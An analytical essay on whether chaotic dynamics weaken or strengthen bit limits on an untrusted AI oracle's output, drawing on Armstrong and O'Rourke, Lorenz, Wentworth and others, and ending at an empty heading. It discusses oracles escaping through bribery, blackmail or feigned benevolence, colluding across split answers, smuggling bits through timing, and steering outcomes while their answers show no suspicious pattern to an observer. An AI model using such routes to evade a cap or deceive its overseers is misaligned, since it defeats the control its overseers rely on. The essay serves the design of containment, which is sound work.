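# Does chaos strengthen or weaken limits on an AI system's output bandwidth?

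## The output limit, chaos, and the question

An output-bandwidth limit caps how many bits an AI system may send out, in total or per unit of time. A bit is one yes-or-no choice, so a system limited to n bits can choose among at most 2^n messages, which is 1,024 for ten bits. AI safety researchers have proposed such caps as a way to use a system they do not trust. They hope that even a system far more capable than its users will have little power over what happens if it can reach the world only through a very narrow channel.

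Chaos complicates that hope. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, small differences grow until they are as large as the system allows, so even a one-bit message could lead to a very different future. The same growth makes that future hard to forecast, and nobody can deliberately choose a future without some forecast of it. Which effect matters more depends partly on the AI system's world model, the internal description of the world's state and laws that it uses to forecast the effects of its messages.

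Armstrong's *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012) is an online forum post about how to build an AI that leaves the world mostly as it would have been without it. A commenter on the post imagines an oracle, which is an AI that only answers questions. A user asks whether a certain computer program will ever halt, and the oracle answers "YES". Seeing the word makes the user sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The oracle is also penalized for changing the world, so it breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane. The ending mocks the penalty, but the sneeze matters for an output limit because it lets a one-bit answer to a question of pure mathematics determine whether a hurricane strikes.

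### Why anyone would cap the output

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a design built on such a cap, the low-bandwidth oracle. They assume that the physical confinement works, so the oracle can affect the world only through its answers. Their other assumptions are deliberately pessimistic: the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, it earns its highest possible reward by escaping, and at least one of its available outputs would eventually lead to its release, perhaps through bribery, blackmail or feigned benevolence. If the oracle can choose freely among its outputs, it will choose one that leads to its release.

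Their remedy is to replace the oracle's free choice with a list of permitted answers. The designers leave out anything that might lead to escape, and the oracle picks one item. At the extreme, the list holds only "yes" and "no". For more general questions, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length K of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones. In one of their examples, the list names the companies on a stock exchange, and the question is which share will do best over the next week. The users read the answer, wait a week and reward the oracle according to how its chosen company ranked.

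The design works only if the reward is episodic, meaning that the oracle optimizes the reward for its current answer and not the state of the world many questions later. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous together. Splitting a question between several oracles carries the same risk. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits but want to choose among 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If they can check the first half and settle its reward before running the second oracle, the scheme is sound. If they can judge the halves only in combination, each oracle can supply half of a message that frees them both.

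A short list of possible messages keeps out the specific kind that persuades or tricks someone into releasing the oracle. The design doesn't limit how much the world after a "yes" will differ from the world after a "no". Armstrong and O'Rourke come closest to addressing this when they warn against questions whose answers can be self-fulfilling, as when a forecast that a share will rise prompts investors to bid up its price. But a sneeze can follow an answer to any question. If every message, however short, can decide whether a hurricane strikes, it is unclear which messages a designer should count as dangerous when estimating K.

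### How small differences grow

Chaos, or sensitive dependence, is motion in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially until they are as large as the system allows. It does not require randomness in the underlying laws. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found it by accident in 1961, using a weather model with only twelve variables. *Chaos at Fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013) reprints his account. Lorenz wanted a closer look at part of an earlier run, so he typed in a line of numbers from an old printout and restarted the program. When he came back about an hour later, the model had simulated about two months of weather, and the new figures looked nothing like the old ones.

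Lorenz suspected a faulty vacuum tube, but the cause was the printout, which gave three decimal places where the computer worked with more. According to Olivia Campbell (2025) in *National Geographic*, one value, 0.506127, was re-entered as 0.506. When Lorenz compared the two runs, he found that they agreed at first, then differed in the last decimal place, then in the one before it. The differences doubled roughly every four days, until all resemblance disappeared in the second month.

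The growth law behind this behaviour is short. If two copies of a system start a small distance d₀ apart, then after a time t the distance between them is approximately

d(t) ≈ d₀ × e^(λt), as long as d(t) stays well below Δ.

Here λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which a small difference grows. A positive λ usually indicates chaos if the system's motion stays within bounds, while a negative λ means that small differences die away. The doubling time is ln 2 / λ, so Lorenz's four days correspond to a λ of about 0.17 per day. Δ is the system size, the largest typical difference possible in the system. Two simulated weathers, for example, stop drifting apart once they are no more alike than two days picked at random from the record.

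Now let the initial difference be a forecaster's mistake. Write δ for the state error, the gap between the world model's description of the present state and the true one. The forecast becomes useless when that gap has grown to Δ, and solving δ × e^(λT) = Δ for the time gives

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ).

T is the prediction horizon, beyond which a forecast is no better than the system's long-run statistics, such as the average weather for the season. Lorenz's rounding error was 0.000127. If, for illustration, the variable ranges over about one unit, then Δ/δ is about 7,900, or 13 doublings. At four days per doubling, the horizon is about 52 days, which agrees with the second month, when Lorenz lost the resemblance. A rounding error a thousand times smaller would have added ten doublings, or another 40 days, so the horizon would still not have doubled.

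Lorenz put the same relation in words in *Predictability* (1972), the talk that gave the butterfly effect its name. Errors in the large-scale pattern of the weather double in about three days, so if these were the only errors, each halving of the observation errors would extend useful forecasts by three days. He added that errors in fine detail, such as the positions of individual clouds, double within hours or less and then spread into the large-scale pattern. The atmosphere therefore has no single λ, and the formula is a first approximation, so measured horizons can differ from it.

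The growth law also applies to the consequences of a message. The output effect, a, is the size of the first physical change that the message makes, such as the puff of air from a sneeze. With a in place of δ, the formula gives the time the message needs to make as much difference as the system allows. A larger λ shortens both this time and the prediction horizon. If someone had made Lorenz's typing error on purpose, it would have replaced the model's entire weather within two months, but that person might have had no idea what the new weather would be.

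### Influence and steering

Influence means changing what would otherwise have happened, whether or not anyone chose the change. Steering means making a chosen outcome more probable than randomly picked messages would make it. The sneeze that happens to avert a hurricane is influence. It would be steering if the oracle had been aiming to avert the hurricane and had said "YES" because that answer made success more likely.

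Steering can be measured in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the system raises the probability of its chosen outcome. If a hurricane would strike a certain coast in 1 per cent of cases under random messages, and the system's choice of message raises this to 8 per cent, the factor is eight, which is three bits of steering. An n-bit message can supply at most n bits of steering. Influence has no such limit, because even a one-bit message selects between two futures that may differ in the place and date of every later storm.

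In his 1972 talk, Lorenz pointed out that if the flap of a butterfly's wings can help cause a tornado, it can equally well help prevent one. He proposed that over the years such tiny disturbances don't change how often tornadoes form, and at most change the order in which weather events occur.

A philosopher of science, Park, in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, gives this a more exact form. Suppose a butterfly flaps its wings and a tornado follows a month later. In a world identical except that the butterfly kept still, the tornado may well not have occurred, so the tornado depends on the flap in the ordinary counterfactual sense. Its probability does not. The word "flap" covers an enormous range of slightly different movements, some of which lead to a tornado and some of which do not, and so does the absence of a flap. After enough time chaotic motion has intermixed the two kinds so finely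 that tornadoes follow in about the same proportion of cases either way. With k standing for the exact state of everything except the butterfly,

P(tornado | flap, k) ≈ P(tornado | no flap, k) ≈ P(tornado).

In Park's phrase, changing almost anything in the distant past will "re-roll the dice" for the present.

The proportions come out equal only if nobody has tailored the exact movement to the outcome, and much of the disagreement over output limits depends on this condition. It is a safe assumption for butterflies, and Park sets the tailored case aside as pathological. A system with a strong world model might be such a case. Anyone with an exact copy of Lorenz's program and its numbers could run it once with 0.506127 and once with 0.506, compare the weather, and enter whichever number led to the better result. The choice would be a gamble only for someone who didn't know the exact state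 or the laws. Nobody has an exact copy of the real atmosphere, and how close a world model can come to one is an empirical question.

The participants in the forum thread were divided along a similar line. One objected that even the switching of transistors inside the oracle's box sends out disturbances that grow whether or not anyone reads an answer. If that is right, a cap on output bits cannot contain the AI's influence. Another replied that these disturbances leave the AI's own probability for any particular claim about the world almost unchanged. Both can be right, because an AI can influence the world without being able to foresee, and so steer, the effects.

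A calculation in Armstrong's post shows how easily the two are confused. He wanted to penalise an AI for the difference between the world with its output and the world without it. One method is to estimate the probability of a given kind of future with and without the output, then subtract. For a hurricane that the output will move to some unknown place, the two estimates are nearly equal, so the penalty is close to zero. The other method is to estimate the size of the difference directly. This gives a large penalty, because the AI can be confident that the hurricane will end up somewhere else even if it can't predict where.

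Confusing the two causes problems. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a failure called chaotic permissiveness. Suppose a designer penalises an AI for every change it causes, intended or not. In a chaotic domain, every possible action eventually moves all the air molecules, so every action incurs the maximum penalty, and the AI is penalised no more for causing a hurricane on purpose than for disturbing a butterfly. An obvious fix is to penalise only foreseeable effects, but the article raises the concern that this might excuse an AI that releases poison into the environment without knowing who will be hurt. An AI can cause harm without aiming it, so a designer who considers only steering will miss some harms.

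### What the limit is supposed to limit

The argument that chaos weakens an output limit is that small outputs can still have large effects. However small a is, under the growth law it reaches Δ in a time that rises only with the logarithm of Δ/a, so making messages shorter or quieter delays the consequences without making them smaller. On this view, the futures reachable through a one-bit channel can differ as much as those reachable through a wide one.

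The argument that chaos strengthens the limit is that chaos makes outcomes hard to predict. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, chaos means that no intelligence can reliably predict certain things, given a small amount of initial uncertainty. Different messages sent through the channel may lead to very different futures, but a system that cannot tell which message leads to which future cannot use its choice of message to steer the outcome.

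These arguments can address different questions, because "the limit" may refer to three things. It may be a cap on how large a change the system can make. In the sneeze example, the question would then be whether "yes" and "no" lead to noticeably different weather, regardless of whether anyone intended the difference. Someone worried about accidents will care about this.

The limit may instead cap how precisely the system can choose an outcome. The question is then whether the oracle can send a hurricane to a particular city in a particular week, which requires both enough messages to choose from and a forecast good enough to tell their effects apart. The quality of the world model therefore matters as much as the number of bits. Someone who fears a hostile or indifferent system with its own aims will care more about this kind of limit.

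Or the limit may cap how long the system can maintain an outcome. Keeping a coast free of hurricanes for ten years is different from diverting one storm, because in a chaotic system the small errors left after the first success start growing at once. A one-shot output, a single message with no later chance to correct its effects, has to account for the whole decade in advance. With feedback, the system can repeatedly observe new errors and correct them while they are still small, but each correction requires a new output. A total allowance of ten bits is therefore much more restrictive than an allowance of ten bits a day, even though both permit the same messages on the first day.

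## What chaos does to the information in an output

An n-bit output can be one of at most 2^n messages, and this number alone limits how much a system can raise the probability of a target outcome. The limit holds whether or not the system's surroundings are chaotic, and even if its world model is perfect.

### Counting the messages

Call everything apart from the message the world state, s. It includes the position of every air molecule, the mood of the person who reads the answer, and anything else that affects what follows. Nobody knows s exactly, so treat it as having a probability distribution. Fix a target in advance, such as a hurricane striking a certain coast in September. For each message m, let h(m, s) equal 1 if sending m in state s leads to the target, and 0 if it doesn't. (If the laws of nature are partly random, h is a probability between 0 and 1, and the argument runs the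 same way.)

In any one state, the system can do no better than to send a message with the highest value of h. The highest of several non-negative numbers is never larger than their sum, so

max over m of h(m, s) ≤ sum over m of h(m, s).

Someone who picks among 2^n messages at random succeeds with a probability equal to the average of the same numbers, which is their sum divided by 2^n. The sum is therefore 2^n times the random picker's chance in that state. Averaging both sides over all the states the world might be in gives

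P(target | best choice) ≤ 2^n × P(target | random message).

Taking base-2 logarithms gives the earlier rule that an n-bit message supplies at most n bits of steering.

The derivation doesn't depend on the quality of the world model. "Best choice" assumes a system that knows s perfectly and can work out every consequence, and a weaker system can't do better. The derivation doesn't depend on the Lyapunov exponent λ either, because it allows h to depend on s in as complicated a way as chaos can produce.

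The derivation requires the message to be the system's only way of affecting the world. If the oracle can choose when to answer, the timing also carries information. A choice among 1,024 different minutes, a span of about 17 hours, adds ten bits to the answer. If the oracle can decline to answer, silence counts as one more message.

The target also has to be chosen before the message is sent. Any message sent into a chaotic world leads to weather whose exact details were extremely improbable beforehand. Someone who named those details as the target afterward would credit a one-bit message with an enormous amount of steering.

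A system can reach the bound exactly without any chaos. Suppose a safe has a four-digit combination, all 10,000 combinations are equally likely, and the system may enter one number from 0000 to 1023. It then has 1,024 possible messages, or ten bits. A random entry opens the safe with probability 1/10,000. A system that knows the combination opens the safe whenever the combination is in its range, which happens in 10.24 per cent of cases, or 1,024 times as often as with a random entry.

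### Ten bits and a one-in-ten-thousand target

If the system is trying to influence the weather instead of opening a safe, and it again has ten bits and a target with a probability of 1/10,000 under random messages, its chance of success is still at most 10.24 per cent. Its actual chance depends on whether its messages lead to different futures and whether it can tell those futures apart.

Suppose that in any given state, all 1,024 messages lead to the same future, perhaps because the target date is too near for any of them to have changed the weather. Every message leads to the target in one state out of 10,000, and no message does in the rest. The system can use a perfect forecast to identify which kind of state it is in, but not to change the result, so the probability of reaching the target stays at 0.01 per cent.

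Now let chaos work for long enough that the 1,024 futures become independent of one another, each with its own 1/10,000 chance of containing the target, and give the system a perfect forecast of them all. It fails only if every one of the futures misses, so its chance of success is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,024 ≈ 9.7 per cent.

This amounts to 9.93 bits of steering out of a possible ten. It falls short because in about one in 200 states, two or more messages would reach the target. The system can send only one of them, so the others add no steering.

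In the final case, the chaos remains but the system has no forecast. In almost a tenth of all states some message still leads to the target, but the system cannot tell which one. Its choice is no better than random, and the probability of reaching the target falls back to 0.01 per cent.

| Futures that follow from the 1,024 messages | Forecast | Probability of the target | Bits of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
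| All the same | Perfect | 0.01% | 0 |
| Independent, through chaos | Perfect | 9.7% | 9.93 |
| Independent, through chaos | None | 0.01% | 0 |
| Most the bound allows | Perfect | 10.24% | 10 |

Chaos can therefore raise the attainable probability up to the bound, but not beyond it. The increase is almost a thousandfold for a system with a perfect forecast, zero for a system with no forecast, and somewhere in between for a system with an imperfect one. If the messages already lead to usefully different futures without chaos, as in the safe example, the probability may already be at the bound, in which case chaos can't raise it further.

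### Where the bound offers little protection

The factor 2^n doubles with every added bit, so the bound stops being useful at modest lengths. For the one-in-ten-thousand target, it allows a probability of 82 per cent at 13 bits and certainty at 14. For a one-in-a-billion target, it allows certainty at 30 bits. A line of 100 characters, stored at eight bits each, contains 800 bits, and 2^800 has 241 digits. No realistic estimate of how unlikely a disaster is could offset a factor of that size. Short answers also add up if the oracle can plan across them, so three ten-bit answers count as 30 bits.

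The guarantee depends on how freely the system can choose its message, not on the message's length. Naming one of 1,024 companies takes ten bits however long their names are. A designer could even permit long outputs and instead require that the system never send any message with more than c times the probability that a fixed random procedure would give it. The same derivation then works with c in place of 2^n. A quantilizer, a proposed type of agent that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of its options, meets this condition with c = 1/q. If it picks from the best 1/1,024 of a vast set of long messages, it has the same guarantee as an optimizer restricted to ten bits.

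The bound is also weak for outcomes that are already likely under random messages. Suppose an engineer asks an oracle which of two valves to close, and closing the wrong one floods the building. A random answer causes a flood half the time, so the bound allows a hostile oracle to cause one with certainty using a single bit. A hostile system may also have many acceptable targets. If any of 1,000 different accidents would serve its purpose, and each has a 1/10,000 chance of happening under random messages, the chance that at least one happens is close to 10 per cent. Four bits are then enough that the bound no longer rules out certain success.

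Armstrong and O'Rourke's assumption that at least one available output would free the oracle falls into this category. If that output would do so in every world state, a random message has at least a 1/2^n chance of releasing the oracle. Multiplying by 2^n then gives a bound of at least 1, which rules nothing out. Keeping the list of messages short is therefore not enough, and the design also has to exclude dangerous messages from it. The bound is most informative about outcomes such as distant weather, where no message works dependably because the right one varies from one world state to another.

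### How optimization fades with distance

While the bound compares the probabilities of a single target, a theorem by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth compares whole distributions of outcomes and follows them as the effects of an output spread. He counts "bits of optimization" by how far an optimizer shifts a distribution from the reference distribution that would apply without the optimizer. For example, a marble might be equally likely to lie in any of 16 slots in a box. If someone tips and shakes the box so that the marble ends up in one of the four slots on the lower side, the number of possibilities has halved twice, which makes two bits of optimization.

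The general measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P ‖ R) = sum over x of P(x) × log₂(P(x) / R(x)),

where P is the distribution with the optimizer at work and R is the reference. For the marble, each of the four remaining slots has gone from a probability of 1/16 to 1/4, a factor of four, and the formula gives log₂ 4 = 2.

Wentworth arranges the world in layers. M₀ is the optimizer's direct output, M₁ is whatever that output affects first, M₂ is what M₁ affects, and so on outwards. He assumes that the optimizer changes only the distribution of M₀. The rule that gives the probabilities of each layer from the layer before is the same with and without the optimizer. The theorem then states that

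D(Mᵢ₊₁) ≤ D(Mᵢ),

where D(Mᵢ) is the divergence between the optimized and reference distributions at layer i. An optimizer can never achieve more bits of optimization far away than it puts into its own output.

The proof splits the joint divergence of two neighbouring layers in two ways. The first gives D(Mᵢ) plus the average divergence that remains in Mᵢ₊₁ once Mᵢ is known. That second term is zero because the rule linking the layers is the same under both distributions being compared. The second gives D(Mᵢ₊₁) plus the average divergence that remains in Mᵢ once Mᵢ₊₁ is known, which is never negative. Since the two sums are equal, D(Mᵢ) must be at least as large as D(Mᵢ₊₁).

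The bits can disappear quickly. Suppose an oracle always answers "yes" and the reference is a coin toss between "yes" and "no", so the output contains one bit of optimization. A week later, a storm has formed in 60 per cent of cases after a "yes" and in 40 per cent after a "no", and the divergence in the weather is about 0.03 bits. After another week the figures are 51 and 49 per cent, and the divergence is about 0.0003 bits. By then the actual weather after a "yes" may differ completely from what would have followed a "no", but the theorem measures only the difference in probabilities. That difference shrinks for the same reason that Park's tornado becomes equally probable with and without the butterfly's flap.

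The inequality itself is classical, as Wentworth acknowledged when a reader pointed it out. If the reference distribution is uniform at every layer, the inequality becomes a version of the second law of thermodynamics, in which the optimized distribution spreads out from layer to layer.

For a single rare target, the theorem also gives a looser bound than counting messages does. Ten bits of divergence would on their own allow a one-in-ten-thousand target to reach a probability of about 81 per cent, while counting allows at most 10.24 per cent. The bounds differ because the count limits the factor by which any target's probability can rise, whereas the divergence limits only an average of logarithms.

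### Compared with what?

Most objections to the theorem concern the reference distribution. One reader tested his understanding on an online game that accepts 10,000 yes-or-no inputs a second. A player can enter 36 million bits in an hour, so any outcome she brings about in that time, such as every character dying at once, must have a probability of at least 1 in 2^36,000,000 under random inputs.

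Another reader replied that a game without a player receives no inputs, rather than random ones, and records this as 36 million zeros. If that is the reference distribution, any other sequence has a probability of zero, so the divergence is infinite and the theorem sets no limit. A uniform reference makes the limit finite, but the reader thought it was then too obvious to need a theorem. A third commenter suggested that a more useful reference might be a player who acts out of habit, without trying to achieve anything, but didn't know how to construct one. Wentworth agreed that his theorem doesn't settle where the reference distribution comes from.

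Another objection was that divergence isn't always what people mean by optimization. Shifting a bell-shaped distribution far sideways without narrowing it produces a large divergence but doesn't reduce the number of likely outcomes.

Using a random message as the reference isolates the effect of the oracle's choice of message, but it leaves out effects that all the messages share, such as people coming to rely on the oracle or someone staying late at the office to read its answer. A designer deciding whether to switch the oracle on at all would want to compare it with silence. That comparison has no finite bound, because a single fixed word on a screen could reliably cause something that would never have happened otherwise.

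A result from statistics makes it possible to use the system's own habits as the reference. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proved it in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), which concerns analysts who keep returning to the same data and risk mistaking its accidents for real patterns. In their setting, a procedure reads a data set and produces one of a limited number of outputs. They compare the real pairing of data and output with a shuffled pairing, in which the output comes from a separate, independent data set. If world states take the place of data sets and messages take the place of outputs, their result says that, for any positive number β,

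P(target | real pairing) ≤ (2^n / β) × P(target | shuffled pairing) + β.

The β is needed to handle messages that the system hardly ever sends. For example, an oracle might answer "no" except in the one case in a million where a "yes" would cause a disaster. In the shuffled pairing, the rare "yes" almost never coincides with the state in which it is dangerous, so the ratio of the disaster's probability in the real pairing to its probability in the shuffled one can be enormous. But the disaster can't happen more often than the oracle says "yes". The proof therefore sets aside every message whose probability is at most β/2^n. There are at most 2^n of these, so their total probability is at most β. For the remaining messages, the factor 2^n/β is large enough to bound the ratio.

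This guarantee has a larger factor than the one for uniformly random messages. With ten bits and β set at 1 per cent, the factor is 102,400, or 16.6 bits instead of ten. But a designer could in principle estimate the shuffled probability from a record of the oracle's normal answers, without assuming that those answers look like random ones.

### When the message depends on an observation

Wentworth's theorem requires the outcome to depend on the message in the same way with and without the optimizer. That condition fails when a system bases its message on an observation of something that also affects the outcome. Wentworth gives a toy example with three one-bit quantities: an action, an unseen bit and an outcome. The unseen bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The outcome is the XOR of the action and the unseen bit, so it is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

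If the action is independent of the unseen bit, the outcome is 50/50 whatever the action is. Changing the action always changes the outcome, so the system has complete influence but no steering. If the system observes the bit before it acts, it can guarantee an outcome of 0 by copying the bit, or 1 by sending the opposite, so it gains one bit of steering.

Yet the output looks no different, because the system copies a bit that is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so its actions are still 50/50. There are zero bits of optimization measured at the output, but one measured at the outcome. The theorem would forbid this increase with distance if its condition held, but the rule linking action to outcome has changed. An action of 1 leads to an outcome of 0 half the time for a blind system, but always for a system that copies the unseen bit. An observer who checked an oracle's answers for suspicious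 patterns could therefore find none, even while the oracle was steering the outcome. The bound from counting messages still holds, because the outcome's probability has only doubled, from one half to one.

In the forum thread about Armstrong's post on reduced impact, one participant used the same function to describe a hurricane. Suppose the XOR of a million small events, including a sneeze, determines whether the hurricane happens. Reversing any single event then reverses the outcome. But if even one of the other events is a fair coin toss that the oracle cannot predict, the probability of a hurricane is 50 per cent with or without the sneeze. The oracle would need some information about every other event before its choice could change the odds.

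Wentworth also asked how much steering one observed bit can add. He first guessed that observing k bits would allow at most k additional bits of optimization, measured here as the amount of information about the system's goal that someone could read off from the outcome. He then accepted a counterexample in which a random 50-bit password protects a channel that can carry a million-bit message. If the system enters the right password, its message gets through. Otherwise the outcome is zero.

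A system that doesn't know the password guesses it with a probability of 1 in 2^50, so on average it controls about a billionth of a bit. A system that has seen the password controls a million bits. Fifty bits of observation have added a million bits of optimization, so the guess was wrong. (A limit of one bit per observed bit does hold for reductions in entropy under Touchette and Lloyd's theorem if, as *Proof Explained* emphasises, one lets the blind system start from whichever distribution of states suits it best.)

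The password doesn't get around a cap on output, because the million bits of control pass through an output of more than a million bits. Under a cap of 60 bits, the system would use 50 for the password and have ten left for control. Under a cap of 40 bits, it could enter only 2^40 of the 2^50 possible passwords, so even a system that knew the right one could open the channel only once in 1,024 times. The example shows that measuring a system's knowledge by its quantity can mislead when assessing output limits, because a few well-placed bits of observation can turn an output that was useless for steering into one that uses its whole allowance.

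One reader found the example artificial, since a lock works only because somebody arranged for a short key to open it. He conceded that no general law can rule out such arrangements, because people do build locks, but he suspected that randomly chosen laws of nature would rarely contain one. Chaotic weather resembles a lock in that the right small disturbance is useless to anyone who doesn't know which one it is. Unlike a password, the right disturbance keeps changing with the state of the atmosphere.

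### A chaotic system in binary digits

The doubling map is simple enough to show exactly what a system needs to know. It takes a number x between 0 and 1, doubles it and discards any whole-number part:

x → 2x mod 1.

For example, the sequence starting from 0.3 continues 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and so on. Small differences double at every step, so λ is ln 2 per step.

In binary, the first digit of x after the point is 0 if x lies in the left half of the interval and 1 if it lies in the right half. The second digit identifies the half of that half in the same way, and so on. Each step of the map doubles x, which moves every digit one place to the left, and then discards the digit that has crossed the point. The digits of x therefore determine its whole future.

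Suppose a system sends one bit, which either flips the 20th digit of x or leaves it alone. The flip changes x by 1/2^20, or about one millionth. Nineteen steps later, this digit is in first place and determines whether x is in the left or the right half. If the target is the right half, a system that has the value of the 20th digit can always succeed by flipping a 0 and leaving a 1. Without that value, its chance is 50 per cent whether or not it flips the digit. This is Wentworth's XOR example, with the 20th digit as the unseen bit. A world model that gives only the first 19 digits correctly locates x to within about two millionths, but it doesn't help, because the map has discarded those 19 digits by the time the 20th reaches first place.

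With ten bits, the system can flip any combination of the 20th to 29th digits, which changes x by less than two millionths. After 19 steps, these digits are in the first ten places, where they determine which of 1,024 equal intervals x lies in. A system that knows the original ten digits can put x in any of these intervals, raising the probability from 1/1,024 to certainty. That is ten bits of steering from ten bits of output, the most that the bound allows. Chaos has enlarged the effect from millionths to the full range of x.

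Holding x in place takes more bits. To keep x in the right half for ten steps in a row, the system must set ten successive digits to 1, which takes its entire output. For 20 steps in a row, its best chance is 1 in 1,024, because the ten digits it can't change would all have to be 1 by luck. If x never moved on its own, one bit would be enough to keep it in the right half for ever, but the push would have to be half as wide as the whole interval. Chaos therefore reduces the size of the push but raises the number of bits needed to maintain the result.

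The map is unrealistic in that it discards a flipped digit one step after the digit reaches first place, and x then continues exactly as if nothing had happened. This occurs only because the change was an exact binary fraction. Adding a third of a millionth to x, for instance, would leave a difference that never disappears. The system would then keep affecting where x lands long after the digits it knew had run out, but it could no longer choose where.

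### "Steerable systems"

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos limits some abilities, even for an intelligence constrained only by the laws of physics. Without better forecasts to plan by, they write, extra intelligence becomes much less useful. One commenter countered, "Another way to describe chaotic systems is steerable systems." He wrote that someone who knows such a system's laws and current state can direct it into a chosen future with an arbitrarily weak influence.

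A second participant replied that anyone who knew the laws and the state precisely could predict the system, so if it is unpredictable in practice, nobody has that knowledge. This participant argued that an agent can control a system only as far as it can predict it. The defence of "steerable" was that an agent with even a tiny influence can keep the system largely under control for as long as it likes, given measurements of some sufficient but finite precision. Without any influence, a forecast from a measurement of finite precision runs out at some finite time.

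The doubling map shows that both sides can be right. Suppose an agent can read the first 20 digits of x and flip the 20th. If it can act only once, its control reaches only 19 steps ahead. To control where x lies after 1,000 steps, it would have to know and change the 1,001st digit. If it can read and act again at every step, it can set each new digit as it arrives in 20th place, so from the 19th step onwards it has chosen every digit that reaches first place. It can continue this indefinitely without measuring more precisely or predicting more than 19 steps ahead. However, it sends one bit at every step, so 1,000 steps of control take 1,000 bits, and a total cap of ten bits would let it choose only ten digits. Another commenter made the related point that a chaotic system stops following instructions once the agent loses its connection to it.

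Heninger and Johnson used pinball as an example of chaos, and one of their critics used the same example to show that skill doesn't have to depend on long forecasts. An expert player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it and avoids the parts of the table where its path becomes chaotic. A capable AI system could likewise prefer plans that work in any weather. For such plans, chaos neither increases nor reduces what a short message can achieve.

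Other agents may be acting on the same system. One participant argued that people who observe and correct more often can cancel a distant intervention with much less intelligence than it took to plan it. In the doubling map, an opponent who waits 18 steps finds the altered digit in second place. He can read just two digits to see what is coming and flip the second one back, although by then he has to move x by a quarter of the interval. The participant added that people can make themselves unpredictable by basing decisions on random numbers that the AI system cannot foresee or affect. If the opponent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to flip the digit, x is equally likely to end up in either half, even if the AI system knew every digit when it sent its message.

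## How far ahead a strong world model can see

An agent that can read 20 digits of x in the doubling map can see 19 steps ahead, and a cleverer agent with the same 20 digits sees no further. Cleverness can help more in forecasting real systems, because part of the error comes from the forecaster's own mistakes, and a strong world model would make fewer of them. How much further ahead it could predict depends on how fast errors grow and which errors remain.

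### Which errors intelligence can reduce

A forecaster may have the laws wrong, as when a weather model uses a crude rule for how clouds form. She may use her measurements poorly when estimating the present state. Or she may lack the computing power to follow the equations in enough detail, so that coarse grids and rounding add errors. A more capable AI system could do better on all three.

Intelligence alone can't determine an unmeasured part of the state unless existing measurements reveal it. Better instruments would help, but somebody has to build them. Even perfect instruments would leave uncertainty from thermal noise (the random motion of molecules) and quantum effects. Heninger and Johnson argue that some of this microscopic uncertainty is impossible to remove.

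Suppose that a flawed model adds new error at a constant rate ε. The total error then grows at the rate λδ + ε, and a starting error δ₀ becomes

δ(t) = (δ₀ + ε/λ) × e^(λt) − ε/λ

for as long as it stays well below the system size. The model's flaws therefore cost about as much as an extra starting error of ε/λ. If ε/λ happens to equal δ₀, an AI system that discovered the exact laws and computed them flawlessly would halve the effective starting error. That would add one doubling time to the horizon, or three days for the large-scale weather patterns in Lorenz's estimate. If the flaws cost 99 times as much as the state error, removing them would add 20 days. Either way, the gain comes only once. After that the state error sets the horizon, and only better data can extend it. Noise that keeps entering from outside also acts like ε, so even a perfect measurement at the start wouldn't make the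 horizon infinite.

Better data extends a forecast only a little, because each halving of the error δ adds only one doubling time, and each halving can take more work than the last. If a forecaster reduces δ by averaging independent readings, each halving takes four times as many readings, because the error shrinks with the square root of their number. Ten more doubling times would take about a million times as many readings.

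### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger worked out such a limit for an idealized game of pinball. Three round disks of radius R stand at the corners of an equilateral triangle, separated by gaps of width L. The player launches a ball among them and tries to keep it bouncing there as long as possible.

Suppose the ball strikes a disk at an angle θ from head-on. If b is the distance between its line of approach and a parallel line through the disk's centre, then b = R sin θ, and the ball leaves at an angle of 2θ to the line on which it came. Two balls that arrive on parallel paths a tiny distance db apart strike at angles that differ by dθ = db / (R cos θ), so their paths diverge by an angle of 2dθ after the bounce. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

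L × 2dθ = 2L / (R cos θ) × db ≥ (2L/R) × db,

because cos θ is never more than 1. Heninger takes R as 2 cm and L as 5 cm, which makes 2L/R equal to 5. The uncertainty in the ball's position therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce.

If two balls start 10⁻¹⁰ metres apart, about the width of an atom, they are 2.4 cm apart after 12 bounces. That is more than a disk's radius, so if one ball hits the next disk in the centre, the other misses it. A player who knows the starting position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict just over three bounces, so a millionfold improvement in precision less than quadruples the number of predictable bounces. Heninger expects a real game to be even harder to predict, since his version has no slope or friction and assumes that the ball's velocity is known exactly.

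He treats an atom's width as the best precision that quantum mechanics allows, which is too strict for a steel ball weighing about 80 grams. The uncertainty principle limits the product of the uncertainties in position and momentum, so an object this heavy could in principle have a position definite to 10⁻¹⁷ metres without its velocity becoming uncertain enough to matter between bounces. But knowing the position ten million times more precisely adds only ten bounces, for a total of 22.

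The essayist Gwern replied that none of this limits skill at pinball, because Heninger had conceded that professionals mostly avoid the chaotic part of the table. They can keep scoring until they get too tired to play, and this would be equally true if the prediction horizon were 120 bounces instead of 12. In Gwern's more general example, one action leads to an environment that is unpredictable even one step ahead, while another reliably earns the highest possible reward. A capable agent always takes the second action, so it doesn't need to model the chaos. In pinball, it might also cheat, for instance by moving the ball with a magnet.

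A limit on prediction therefore limits skill only at goals that require passing through the chaos, such as Heninger's goal of keeping the ball among the disks. Gwern's reply also assumes that the player can press the flippers as often as necessary. An oracle that gives one short answer is more like Heninger's player, who can only watch after launching the ball.

### Why the weather's horizon stays finite

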